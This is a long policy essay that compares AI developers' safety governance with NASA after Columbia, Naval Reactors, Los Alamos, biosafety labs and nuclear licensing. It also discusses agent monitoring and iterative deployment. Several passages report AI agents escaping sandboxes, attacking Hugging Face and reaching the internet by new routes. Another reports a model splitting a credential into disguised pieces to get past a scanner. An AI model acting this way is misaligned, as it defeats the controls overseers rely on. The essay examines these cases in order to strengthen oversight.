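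SB 53 also omits outside evaluators from its list of who can receive protected reports. It protects a researcher who tells the attorney general about a catastrophic danger but not one who tells METR, even though METR is more likely to understand the danger. Legislators could fix this by adding evaluators that a developer has already given access to its systems, with limits on what the evaluators may pass on.

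## Independent technical authority: who can refuse or stop a model

An engineer's report that a safety test was skipped achieves little unless somebody can hold the launch. NASA's safety office could do so in principle, because it signed a certificate of readiness before every space shuttle flight and could have refused. In February 2003, the shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its way home, killing all seven astronauts, because foam from its fuel tank had damaged a wing during launch. The investigators then asked why the safety office had been so ineffective.

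### What the Columbia investigators found

According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the loss of Columbia as the foam strike did. Shuttle managers "bought" safety services from offices at NASA's centres, so the programme's budget determined how much scrutiny it got, and safety staff owed their jobs to the programmes they judged. One division chief at the Johnson Space Center had four roles across the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters. He ran a safety review for headquarters before each launch while advising the shuttle's manager on safety, so NASA relied on him to assess his own work independently.

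NASA had heard similar complaints for decades. After a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, Congress made the agency create separate safety offices, but the programmes paid for them. After the loss of *Challenger* in 1986, a presidential commission asked for an independent office with direct authority over safety. NASA created the office but gave it neither that authority nor its own money for safety work across the agency. In 1990 government auditors again objected to how safety work was funded, but NASA did not change it.

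The effects showed in the shuttle's waivers, which are formal permissions to proceed without meeting a safety requirement. NASA tracked 4,222 hazards that could each destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and it had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. More than 36% of those waivers, or over 1,100, had gone unreviewed for the previous ten years. Some waivers were surely reasonable, since engineers cannot redesign every part, but a waiver that nobody reviews has in practice replaced the requirement.

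NASA had also reversed the burden of proof. While *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of where the foam had hit. Managers refused, so the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that might have shown it. NASA later told investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the mere hint of a problem, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that this was not true in practice. An AI developer's claim that anyone on its staff can stop a training run may be untrue in the same way.

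### The authority the board recommended

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board told NASA to set up an independent Technical Engineering Authority that would:

- write and maintain the shuttle's technical requirements
- be the only body that could waive them
- analyse hazards across the whole system, and decide which events counted as anomalies
- verify for itself that each shuttle was ready to launch

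The authority would receive its funding directly from headquarters and have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Warwick, reporting for FlightGlobal, quotes board member Stephen Turcotte as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

The power to decide what counts as an anomaly is easy to overlook. OpenAI's on-call staff used it on 27 June, when they let the ExploitGym run continue.

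The board took its model largely from the US Navy. A manager in the SUBSAFE submarine programme who wants to depart from a requirement needs approval from two bodies, one with the final say on technical requirements and one that verifies compliance. At Naval Reactors, which runs the Navy's nuclear propulsion, the engineers responsible for the technical requirements are also responsible for safety, rather than a separate office that oversees them.

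The board also offered a comparison, which HRO research usually lacks. The Aerospace Corporation independently verifies that US Air Force rockets are ready to launch, and the board put their failure rate at 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial rockets. The board credited the process with significantly reducing engineering errors. But military and commercial rockets may differ in design, age and budget, so independent verification may explain only part of the gap.

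### What NASA built

NASA placed an Independent Technical Authority in its Chief Engineer's office and named engineers as "warrant holders" for major systems, such as the orbiter, and for engineering disciplines. According to a status report carried by SpaceRef, an outside task group found that this met the intent of the board's management recommendations because it took technical requirements out of the shuttle programme's direct control.

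NASA soon replaced the single technical authority with three. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* lists them as engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medical. Each consists of individuals at several levels of the agency, under a rule that took effect in March 2007. The board had wanted a single authority, but the three were still organizationally and financially separate from programme managers. According to a NASA memo (2018), the agency's Mission Support Council left the structure and the independent funding unchanged, and a procedure at NASA's Ames centre that relies on the scheme is in effect until March 2027.

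The reform fixed the dependence on programme money that investigators had criticized since 1990, and this is better evidence for it than the shuttle's later safety record. That record is too short to show whether the reform worked. NASA flew 22 more shuttle missions without losing any, but it had lost two in its first 113, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was still about two in three.

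### Six parts of independence

Nearly every company describes its safety team as independent. The Columbia findings suggest six more specific things to check.

- *Separate budget.* Can the head of research or product cut the authority's resources? At an AI developer these include computing power. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports OpenAI's estimate that its new monitoring needs about 20% more computing power on top of the work it monitors. A research chief who controls the chips could weaken the monitoring without touching anyone's salary.
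- *Separate reporting line.* Who decides whether the head of the authority gets promoted or fired?
- *Ownership of requirements.* Who can change a safety threshold, and who decides whether a test is finished?
- *Sole power to waive.* Can anybody else allow work to proceed when it does not meet a requirement?
- *Access to data.* Can the authority read logs and test models without asking the team it is judging? The logs also have to exist. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI said it had previously monitored only its "highest risk workloads" closely, so even a fully independent authority might have known little about the rest.
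- *Burden of proof.* When evidence is missing, does the work wait or go ahead?

A developer can't judge how independent its technical authority is by adding up scores for each part, because one missing part can make the others ineffective. NASA's safety office signed the launch certificate, but it relied on the programme for money and analysis, so its signature provided little independent check.

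### How the developers compare

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews test results and makes recommendations, and a Safety and Security Committee of board members oversees the process. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of carrying out its safety framework. It also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its board. Google DeepMind has internal councils, including an AGI Safety Council.

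The table applies the six checks to the frameworks these companies had in 2025. Anthropic has since rewritten its framework, and the others may also have reassigned some of these powers.

| Part | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate budget | None promised | None promised, though the officer oversees resources for the framework | None promised |
| Separate reporting line | Committee yes; advisory group no | Trust yes; officer no | No, senior managers lead the councils |
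| Ownership of requirements | Company leadership, on the advisory group's recommendation | The board, after consulting the Trust | No single owner named |
| Sole power to waive | No; leadership can accept remaining risk, and the board can reverse the decision | Shared by the officer and the chief executive | Unclear; the councils can approve plans for dangerous models |
| Access to data | Advisory group sees test reports; committee can demand information | Officer sees test reports; board and Trust see them before release | Not spelled out |
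| Burden of proof | On those who want to release, once a model reaches a listed danger level | On those who want to release, who must show the model is below the level or properly safeguarded | On those who want to release, once a model reaches a listed danger level |

All three do best on the burden of proof and worst on funding. A company may protect its safety team's money and computing power without saying so in its published framework, but it would have strong reason to announce it.

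Anthropic's officer had more formal power than OpenAI's advisory group because he made decisions jointly with the chief executive. But in 2024 the company gave the post to Jared Kaplan, who was already its chief science officer. He was judging research that he also helped to lead, a milder version of the conflict at the Johnson Space Center. A senior scientist may have the standing to refuse a launch where a junior safety manager would lack it, but he also has more reason to want the research to go ahead.

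### Advising, delaying and stopping

An advisory body depends on somebody else to act. A body with the power to delay can hold a launch until the developer meets a condition. A body with the power to stop can refuse outright, and nobody on the project can restart the work without its consent.

OpenAI's advisory group can only advise, but the company said in 2024 that its board committee could delay a release. The terms of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring also let the committee halt a release that the safety framework would allow. Anthropic's Trust has no direct power over a particular model, though it can eventually replace the directors who do. Google DeepMind's councils can delay the release of a dangerous model by withholding approval.

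These powers mostly concern releases, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test. On 9 November 2026 OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system that can cut off a research job's access to models. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research job in which a model works as an agent must now have an approved safety case, a written argument that the work is acceptably safe. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that either a researcher or a monitoring system can order a stop.

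Letting a monitoring system order the stop is an improvement because it could prevent a delay like the two hours that California alleges in the September incident. The value of prior approval depends on who gives it. If a team can approve its own safety case, the requirement adds only paperwork. OpenAI would have part of the independent authority that the Columbia board called for if someone outside the team had to approve the safety case and agree before a stopped job restarts. A researcher who can stop only her own job would still have less authority to halt work than a deckhand on an aircraft carrier.

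### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary agreement on AI safety. Trump posted it as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", while the document itself has the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* makes clear that these are the same text. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its four commitments, under which each company must:

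1. run "robust internal controls" that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during both training and deployment, and keep them from hacking other systems
2. "empower an internal team" to check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls as well
4. give an independent committee of its board the job of overseeing all this and receiving the reports

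The accord calls the auditor and the board committee independent, but not the internal team. It also doesn't say that the team owns any requirement, grants waivers or can refuse a launch. A company could apparently comply with a team that reports to the head of product, finds problems and asks other people to fix them. NASA's safety staff had roughly that role before the *Columbia* accident. The board committee is more promising because its directors could insist on delaying a launch, but they would usually depend on what the internal team and the auditor told them.

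The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, broadly welcomes the accord but sees several gaps. A new developer that never signed could ignore it, and smaller companies had no say in rules that may eventually govern them. Nobody has specified who decides whether controls are "robust", or whether a good audit protects a company from legal action. Cato suggests the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company for breaking a public promise, but says the accord leaves the possible sanctions and the limits on government power unclear. Cato worries that an administration could use this vagueness against companies it dislikes.

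The accord's failure to define "robust" matters most for technical authority, because whoever defines the term sets the requirement. Each company will probably define it for itself, at least until the signatories agree on the common standards they have promised to discuss. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor. Cato considers it an advantage that companies can choose their own auditors, since government licensing can be slow and rigid. But an auditor who wants to be rehired depends on the company, much as NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme.

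### An unfinished evaluation on launch day

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on Tuesday. The developer's rules require a completed test of whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon before release, but that day the test is 70% complete. Nothing alarming has turned up, and the rest will take three more days. The head of product wants to launch anyway.

With a full technical authority, the head of product could ask for a waiver but could not grant one. The authority would also decide whether the test was finished. Otherwise, a manager could declare that 70% was enough, and no waiver would appear in the records.

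The authority could refuse the launch or set conditions. For example, it might allow the launch for three days only, with the strictest filters on biology questions, if the company agreed to withdraw the model should the remaining results be bad. This makes sense only if the developer offers the model as a service. If it plans to publish the weights, the authority should make it wait for the results, because published weights cannot be withdrawn. In either case, the authority should tell the board committee, any outside evaluator relying on the test, and the staff running it, who might otherwise learn from the launch announcement that the company had not waited for their results.

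Under the 2025 frameworks, OpenAI's advisory group could recommend waiting, but the company's leadership would decide. The board committee could then halt the release if it learned of the decision in time. At Anthropic, both the chief executive and the officer would have to accept the incomplete evidence, and the board and the Trust would see the reports before release. Google DeepMind's framework required approval once a model reached a listed danger level, but the unfinished test was meant to determine whether the model had reached that level. The rule should therefore treat a model as dangerous until the test is complete. Under the White House accord, the internal team would presumably report the unfinished test to the board committee, but none of the four commitments requires the company to delay the launch.

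The head of product might appeal a refusal to the chief executive. Few companies will give an official a veto that the chief executive can never overrule, and a chief executive who can replace the official could get around such a veto anyway. A more realistic rule would let the chief executive overrule the official only in writing, naming the unmet requirement, and only after telling the board committee. A determined chief executive could still launch the model, but there would be a written record of who made the decision.

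### Would the authority fall behind the research?

The best objection to a separate authority is that its staff would soon stop understanding the models they judge. AI methods change within months, and the people who build a model know the most about its odd behavior. An authority that has fallen behind could block harmless work and approve something dangerous because the paperwork looked familiar. Letting it decide would also conflict with the HRO principle that decisions should go to whoever knows the most.

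The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found safety staff who knew too little, but they worked in an arrangement that depended on the programme, and keeping them close to it had not kept them well informed. In meetings, the Board says, the other side almost always had more information and more capacity for analysis.

Naval Reactors addresses the problem by regularly rotating key headquarters staff into field positions, and its director serves for at least eight years. The Aerospace Corporation had about 2,200 technical staff and its own laboratories when the board studied it, so it could check a rocket maker's analysis by doing its own. An AI developer could move researchers into the authority for a year or two and give them enough computing power to repeat important tests.

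The authority also would not need to approve every experiment. The Navy's fleet operates its reactors within limits set by an independent division of Naval Reactors. A developer's authority could let researchers freely run agents that have no network access and no powerful hacking skills, and require approval only for work outside those limits. It would have to revise the limits as models improved, but that would be much less work than reviewing thousands of jobs.

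A researcher who rotates into the authority and expects to return to her old team next year may hesitate to refuse that team's launch, especially if her former manager will decide on her next promotion. The company could let the authority set her pay while she works there and guarantee her a place on a different team afterwards. A year away from research would probably also leave an AI researcher more out of date than a naval engineer, because AI models change far faster than reactor designs.

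## Whether a research laboratory can be a high-reliability organization

Naval Reactors can set limits for the fleet because its engineers understand how a reactor behaves within and beyond them. Researchers at an AI developer train a new model partly to find out what it will do. If an organization exists to make discoveries, practices from aircraft carriers and power stations may not fit it at all.

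### What the original HROs knew

*Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (La Porte and Consolini, 1991) describes the conditions in which the original HROs operated. They had to avoid any failure large enough to cripple them while coping with sudden peaks in demand. Their staff understood almost all the technical aspects of their work and worried about the little they didn't understand. The organizations wrote procedures for whatever they could analyse and improved them by learning from small errors, but would not risk large errors in order to learn from them. In emergencies, people took on roles they had rehearsed.

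A research laboratory can't easily meet these conditions. Procedures are based on what worked before, drills prepare people for emergencies that somebody can already describe, and staff notice anomalies because they know what normal looks like. A laboratory exists to do things that nobody has done, so its most interesting work has no tested procedure, no drill and no established norm against which to spot anomalies.

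The evidence is weaker for stable tasks and long training, which people often add to the list of conditions. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts noted that electrical utilities and air traffic control both stress careful selection, long training and stable teams. Yet the Navy performs well with young crews, in a working environment it has to rebuild from scratch about every eighteen months.

Tasks can also change quickly without a disaster. Boin and van Eeten (2013), in *The Resilient Organization*, studied California's electricity grid operator, which normally arranged supply in real time for only the last per cent or so of demand. During the crisis of 2000–2001 its markets stopped working, and staff sometimes had to arrange about a quarter of the peak supply in real time. They brought analysts into the control room, adapted planning models to give immediate feedback, and kept blackouts close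 to the level of earlier years. But reserves fell to 1.5% or less on 38 occasions, when the standard required 7%, and operators attributed some of their success to luck. They also understood electricity grids thoroughly, whereas AI developers have no comparable understanding of their models.

### Whether NASA could have been an HRO

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared NASA with three organizations that successfully manage high risk, and found NASA's safety culture badly lacking. *Assessing NASA's Safety Culture* (Boin and Schulman, 2008) argues that the board misread the research on high-reliability organizations (HROs). It concludes that NASA's human spaceflight programmes had never been HROs and never could be, and suggests a different category, the "reliability-seeking organization". The shuttle flew more than 100 times, but it remained a developmental craft whose safety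 nobody could prove.

According to Boin and van Eeten, NASA had most of the features that researchers associate with HROs, including technical competence, clear awareness of the disasters it had to prevent, and elaborate procedures for preventing them. They think its strict engineering culture contributed to both shuttle losses. Engineers treated a design as a hypothesis to test, and each safe return seemed to confirm it. Doubts counted only if someone could support them with data. The night before *Challenger*'s launch, engineers at the contractor Thiokol suspected that cold weather would stop the booster rockets' seals from working. Their charts contained conflicting evidence, they could not make a convincing technical case, and they gave way.

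An AI researcher who finds a model's behavior odd but cannot yet measure it is in much the same position. A good rule would let a doubt without data justify a limited delay or one more test. For the engineers who worried about the foam that hit *Columbia*, that test would have been a set of pictures. The rule would not let every doubt stop the work, because NASA had learned during the Apollo programme that engineers will go on testing an experimental craft forever.

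Boin and Schulman are probably right that NASA could not be a high-reliability organization (HRO), but that does not excuse all of its safety failures. NASA could have reviewed its old waivers without understanding the shuttle any better. Even an organization that can never be an HRO may be able to become much safer.

### Los Alamos after two deaths

In August 1945 the physicist Harry Daghlian was stacking heavy bricks around a plutonium core at Los Alamos, the US nuclear weapons laboratory, to see how close he could bring it to a self-sustaining chain reaction. He dropped a brick onto the core, and the burst of radiation killed him within four weeks. The laboratory then required at least two people at every such experiment, two instruments with audible alarms, and a written plan.

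Nine months later, Louis Slotin was lowering a beryllium half-shell over the same core in front of seven other people, using the blade of a screwdriver to keep a gap open. The screwdriver slipped, and he died nine days later.

After Slotin's death, Los Alamos stopped doing these experiments by hand, and operators instead ran them on machines from a control room about a quarter of a mile away. Bringing the parts together, counting neutrons and shutting the machine down became routine. Physicists still chose which shapes and materials to try, and the results could surprise them. In 1954 and 1957, an assembly called Godiva produced much larger bursts than they intended. The second wrecked the assembly, but neither injured anyone.

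The rules introduced after Daghlian's death did not save Slotin, but keeping people farther from the experiments made later mistakes survivable. A laboratory can understand the barrier around an experiment without fully understanding the experiment itself. This is encouraging for AI developers, though their barriers are harder to trust. Physicists can calculate how radiation weakens with distance, but OpenAI's agents found new routes to the internet after the company had blocked the ones it knew about.

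Routine work at Los Alamos could also be dangerous. In December 1958, a chain reaction in a plutonium-recovery tank killed Cecil Kelley, a worker in the processing plant who was not running an experiment.

### High-containment biology

*High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* suggests dangerous biological research as another possible comparison, although Arnold had found no evidence on it. Between 1943 and 1969, hundreds of staff at the US Army's biological laboratories at Fort Detrick caught infections from their work, and three died. Safety staff there helped develop the sealed cabinets and air filtering that such laboratories now use.

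In a laboratory at the highest of the four biosafety levels, researchers wear suits with their own air supply or reach into a sealed cabinet through gloves. They follow fixed steps for entering, leaving, handling samples and decontaminating waste, even though they are still working out what a virus does inside a cell and which experiment to try next.

One weak point is the decision that material is safe to leave containment. In June 2014, staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) were testing a faster way to identify dangerous bacteria. They treated anthrax with a chemical not shown to kill it, saw no growth in the samples after 24 hours, and sent the material to laboratories with less protection. About a week later, a staff member noticed bacteria growing on the original plates. Dozens of people may have been exposed to live anthrax without protection, though nobody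 fell ill. The containment procedures were routine, but the procedure for making material safe to release was new and poorly tested.

Good containment also doesn't make an experiment a good idea. In 2011 two research groups worked out how to make bird flu viruses spread through the air between ferrets. A good laboratory could contain the viruses, but anyone could read the method once it was published. Flu researchers paused this kind of work for about a year while governments and scientists argued about it.

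### Experimental flight test

Test pilots fly aircraft whose behavior nobody fully knows, but they make nearly everything else about the flight routine. A written card lists each manoeuvre in order. Engineers on the ground watch the measurements and can call off the test, and a second aircraft often flies alongside. The exploratory part is flying at a speed or height the aircraft has never reached, which the pilot approaches in small steps.

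The X-15, a rocket plane that reached the edge of space, made 199 flights between 1959 and 1968, and one pilot died. This was a good record for such an aircraft, but at that rate an airport with 400 daily departures would lose about two planes a day. Flight testing can become much safer and still be far less reliable than an airline.

A routine can also lead a test team to explain away a warning. In April 2011 a Gulfstream G650 business jet rolled unexpectedly and crashed during a takeoff test in New Mexico, killing all four people on board. The aircraft had rolled the same way in two earlier tests, but the crew had recovered both times. Federal investigators found that Gulfstream had not properly investigated those events and had set the target takeoff speeds too low. The team had kept changing the pilots' technique when it should have questioned those speeds.

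### Habits from universities and start-ups

La Porte, in a history volume from NASA (2006), called organizational culture a "slippery concept", so it helps to look at particular habits. AI researchers inherited openness and individual autonomy largely from universities, while speed and a dislike of fixed procedures owe more to start-ups. Each affects HRO practice differently:

| Inherited norm | How it helps | How it hinders |
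|---|---|---|
| Openness | Outsiders can attack the accepted explanation of a result, which supports reluctance to simplify | A published method can be dangerous in itself |
| Individual autonomy | A junior researcher can overrule a senior one on a subject she knows better, which supports deference to expertise | Nobody may know everything that is running, which weakens sensitivity to operations |
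| Speed | Teams get practice at fixing surprises | Investigating a small anomaly feels like a waste of time, which weakens preoccupation with failure |
| Few fixed procedures | Staff are used to improvising, which supports resilience | Staff have no agreed standard against which to notice a departure |

Deference to expertise is the principle that research culture supports best, but *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* points out that the person who is best at designing AI may not think much about security. A carrier deckhand who knows how landings work usually also knows how they go wrong. At an AI developer, the expert on training a model and the expert on whether a sandbox will contain it may be different people, so the company has to specify which decisions each of them makes.

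Commercial secrecy has already made the leading developers less open. Openness is an academic habit that helps safety, and these developers could lose it while keeping the academic habits that hinder safety.

In July 2026, Navaie proposed a more deliberate set of norms in a code for safety and alignment research. Its eight principles include independent verification and explicit accounting for uncertainty. A four-level disclosure ladder is intended to let others check a claim without making dangerous or commercially sensitive details public. The code is meant to make claims easier to audit, and Navaie does not offer it as proof that any system is safe.

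In Navaie's pilot study of ten papers, nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks, but only four reported worst-case or adversarial results. With so few papers, the true share reporting such results could be anywhere from about 17% to 69%. A separate audit of eight papers found almost no structured records of uncertainty. Researchers evidently admit that they may be wrong, but a decision-maker needs to know how wrong and in which cases. The code would help with that, but it covers research claims, not how to run an agent safely overnight. Navaie also recognizes that a laboratory that adopts the code alone may put itself at a disadvantage.

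### When agents do much of the work

Handlers on an aircraft carrier maintain sensitivity to operations by tracking every plane with pieces on a tabletop model of the deck. Anthropic's self-reported figures from September 2026 suggest how much harder this is when AI agents are part of the workforce.

Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision, and that the company based the estimate on Slack and other internal records. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. Outsiders have little to compare these numbers with. Georgetown University research centre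 CSET's *When AI Builds AI* warns that public evidence on the subject comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company releases.

Nobody can watch 30,000 agents, so Anthropic relies on automated monitors. One checks every action on the platform before the agent takes it. According to Raj, this monitor blocked about 1 in 47,000 of the more than one billion agent decisions that Anthropic analysed from August, or over 21,000 actions, roughly 700 a day. A second system examines activity afterwards and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, about 50 of which reach a person.

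These figures show how often the monitor intervened but not how often it should have. If half of the blocked actions were dangerous and the monitor catches 99% of dangerous actions, it would have missed about 100 in August. Those misses would make up one decision in ten million, so staff would be very unlikely to find them by reading a random sample. Staff could instead plant 300 known bad actions. If the monitor caught them all, its miss rate for actions like those would probably be below 1%.

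Staff would also need something like the tabletop model of the deck, showing which systems each group of agents can reach and which agents can communicate. With such a picture, OpenAI's leaders might have learned of the agents' message board before the July outage.

More agents do not necessarily provide more cross-checking. A dozen people listening for a wrong engine setting on a carrier are unlikely to all miss it for the same reason. Thousands of copies of one model may share a blind spot, and a monitor built from the same model may share it too. In July, most of the agents on OpenAI's message board joined the attack on Hugging Face.

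Deference to expertise also needs a limit here. An agent that wrote most of an experiment may know more about it than its supervisor, but that is no reason to let the agent decide whether the experiment is safe. The supervisor needs time to understand the work, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. An HRO would slow the work until the reviewers could keep up, but a developer that uses agents to go faster will be reluctant to do this.

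### Running the dangerous part as operations

Drawing on the example of Los Alamos, an AI developer could treat large training runs and internal deployment as operations with fixed procedures, and leave researchers free to choose which ideas to pursue. Developers already think partly in these terms. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) separates research from engineering, which includes setting up infrastructure and overseeing training. For safety, however, whether work follows fixed procedures should depend on how hazardous it is rather than on the job title of the person doing it.

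Under this arrangement, a researcher with a new way of scoring a model's answers could try it whenever she liked on a small model with no tools. To try it on the company's most capable model, with agents that can run commands, she would hand her plan to an operations team. She would still choose the scoring method, but the team would control the agents' network access, confirm that the monitors work, watch the run day and night, and stop it if something unexpected happened. The team would follow the same steps for every run, even though nobody could predict the result.

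Researchers could fairly object that many ideas only become interesting on a large model, so the operations team would control their research. This arrangement would delay some of their work. But the largest runs already need planning because they occupy thousands of chips, and the physicists at Los Alamos accepted a similar inconvenience. A harder problem is that small models keep getting more capable, so the developer would have to redraw the line with each generation, probably before it had much evidence about where it should go.

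Researchers also cannot be free to pursue every idea, as the bird flu experiments showed. Somebody outside the project should review an idea such as OpenAI's persistent, cooperative research model before training starts and warn the operations team so they can strengthen the barriers.

The developer should be strictest about moving a model from this regime to a weaker sandbox or to wider use inside the company. Its researchers may trust a test that is too short or too easy to reveal the danger, as the CDC's staff did with their 24-hour check. They should first run the test on a model they already know to be dangerous, and rely on another model's pass only if the dangerous one fails.

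## Releasing models in steps and learning from use, judged by nuclear norms

No laboratory test finds every fault in a model, so OpenAI has long argued that developers should also learn from real use. It calls this policy iterative deployment, which means releasing successive models early and using what it learns to improve the safeguards. A nuclear operator, by contrast, may not start a reactor until a regulator has accepted that the plant is safe. Reactors also start up in steps, but nuclear engineers decide before each step what result would make them stop.

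### How OpenAI came to release in steps

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs of English, but held back the full version because it feared people would use the model to produce fake news and spam. It released a small version first, then larger ones over the next nine months, and published the full model in November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse.

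Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made releasing models in steps a general strategy in his 2023 essay "Planning for AGI and beyond". He argued that developers should learn from less powerful systems so that they never face a problem they have only one chance to get right. He also wrote that OpenAI would significantly change its plans if the dangers of deployment outweighed the benefits, and that developers might at some point need independent review before training a new system.

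OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) gives a different account of GPT-2. The company says it used to expect artificial general intelligence to arrive in a single jump. If that were true, developers could prepare only by treating weak systems with "outsized caution", as OpenAI says it did with GPT-2. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and it says people make the next one safe by learning from the current one.

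Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had worked on the GPT-2 release, objected that the release was already iterative deployment, since the company released the model in stages and shared lessons at each one, as Fortune (2025) reports. He also complained that the new account seemed to dismiss concerns as alarmist unless somebody could prove that danger was imminent. Brundage's argument is stronger. In 2019 OpenAI withheld each larger version until it had looked for misuse of the smaller ones, so it was release that had to be justified.

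By July 2026 OpenAI was applying the same idea inside the company. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. Staff told it to post some results only on Slack, but the task's instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, then posted the results on GitHub. In another case a scanner blocked it from using a credential, so it split the credential into two disguised pieces and put them back together later.

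OpenAI paused access to the model, turned these failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions. It then restored limited access and concluded that the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". It published this on 20 July, the day its responders found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files.

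OpenAI's position in November was closer to the nuclear industry's. OpenAI now says a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. It also trains its frontier models without live internet access, and says these requirements slow its releases.

### The premises behind early release

The argument for iterative deployment has four premises: use reveals faults that tests miss, early failures are small, society adapts as models improve, and developers fix each fault before the next step. The first premise is well supported. OpenAI's existing tests missed what the long-running model did, and no developer could test every task that millions of people will think of.

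The premise that failures will be small depends on capabilities growing steadily. *Frontier AI regulation* (2023), which OpenAI published a few months after Altman's essay, warns that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and are hard to stop from spreading. If so, the first failure of a new kind may be large.

In a statement of principles quoted in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, OpenAI says that steady progress lets society adapt and tell developers about risks and benefits. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have compared this to cars, which became safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. The comparison is less reassuring than they intend, because Americans had been driving for more than sixty years before federal rules required seat belts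 in new cars, and a great many died in crashes in the meantime. AI developers release new models every few months, so rules that came as slowly would lag many models behind.

Fixes do not always arrive in time. OpenAI repaired its long-running model before giving it back to staff, but in early July it resumed cyber evaluations two days after an outage, and its agents were soon back on the internet.

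### Permission before operation

Under the traditional American procedure, a company that wants to run a reactor needs a permit to build it and then a licence to operate it. Before granting the licence, the NRC reviews a detailed safety analysis and must find reasonable assurance that operation will not endanger the public. The licence sets limits on how the plant may run. For example, if a required backup pump is out of service for longer than the licence allows, the operator must shut the reactor down.

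The operator may later change the plant without permission only if the change passes several tests, one of which is that it increases the likelihood of an accident at most minimally. Under this rule, a developer could probably fix a bug in a chatbot's display without permission, but would need a new review to replace the model with one much better at hacking.

Nuclear designers assume that any single protection may fail, so they use several layers, an approach called defence in depth. They try to prevent faults, catch and correct those that occur before they cause accidents, and control the accidents they foresaw. They also prepare to limit the damage from worse accidents and protect people nearby. At Three Mile Island, about half the core melted, but the containment building kept nearly all the radioactive material inside. The layers must not share a weakness, however. At Fukushima in 2011,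 one tsunami disabled most of the emergency generators at a plant with six reactors.

OpenAI says it also uses defence in depth, and the idea suits AI well. However, an AI agent may try to get past the sandbox and then the monitor to finish its task, whereas a flood does not seek out a nuclear plant's generators. A developer therefore has to test its layers against an adversary that tries to defeat all of them.

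High-reliability organizations refuse to risk large errors for the sake of learning, an approach researchers call "trial without error". The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued against it in *Searching for Safety* (1988), because a society that forbids any trial until it is proven harmless also loses the knowledge that makes things safer. His argument is probably the best defence of iterative deployment, and it is persuasive about early chatbots, but it assumes that people can survive the errors they learn from.

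### How reactors and aircraft proceed in steps

Unit 3 of the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia first sustained a chain reaction on 6 March 2023 but did not reach full power until 29 May. During this stage of start-up, called power ascension, operators hold the reactor at several levels, typically around 25%, 50% and 75% of full power. At each level they compare temperatures, pressures and neutron readings with the values engineers calculated beforehand. They also shut down equipment on purpose to see how the plant responds. If a reading falls outside its limits, they hold or reduce power until they understand why.

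In June the operators at Vogtle found a degraded seal in the main generator, which delayed commercial service by about a month, to the end of July. As OpenAI would predict, running the plant revealed a fault that earlier tests had missed.

Aircraft makers do something similar when they expand a new aircraft's envelope, the range of speeds and altitudes at which pilots may fly it. One danger is flutter, a vibration that can build up and tear off a wing within seconds. At each speed, engineers shake the wing and measure how quickly the vibration dies away. They use the trend to predict whether the next speed is safe, and the pilot goes no faster if the vibration is dying away too slowly.

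These methods work because each step resembles the one before. A reactor running at 25% power is the same machine that will later run at 100%, with less heat. A developer's next model, however, is a different system, and nobody has a measurement that predicts its worst behavior as well as a vibration test predicts flutter in an aircraft. Slowing down doesn't solve this problem, although it gives people more time to look for such behavior.

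### When learning by steps is safe

The reactor and the aircraft suggest four conditions under which a developer can safely learn from use.

When a developer releases models in steps, everyone affected must be able to recover from the worst failure at each step. A chatbot that gives bad advice can seriously harm one person, but people can still correct or withdraw the chatbot. The harm from an agent that can break into networks may be unbounded, especially if the agent is better at escaping than its developer expects.

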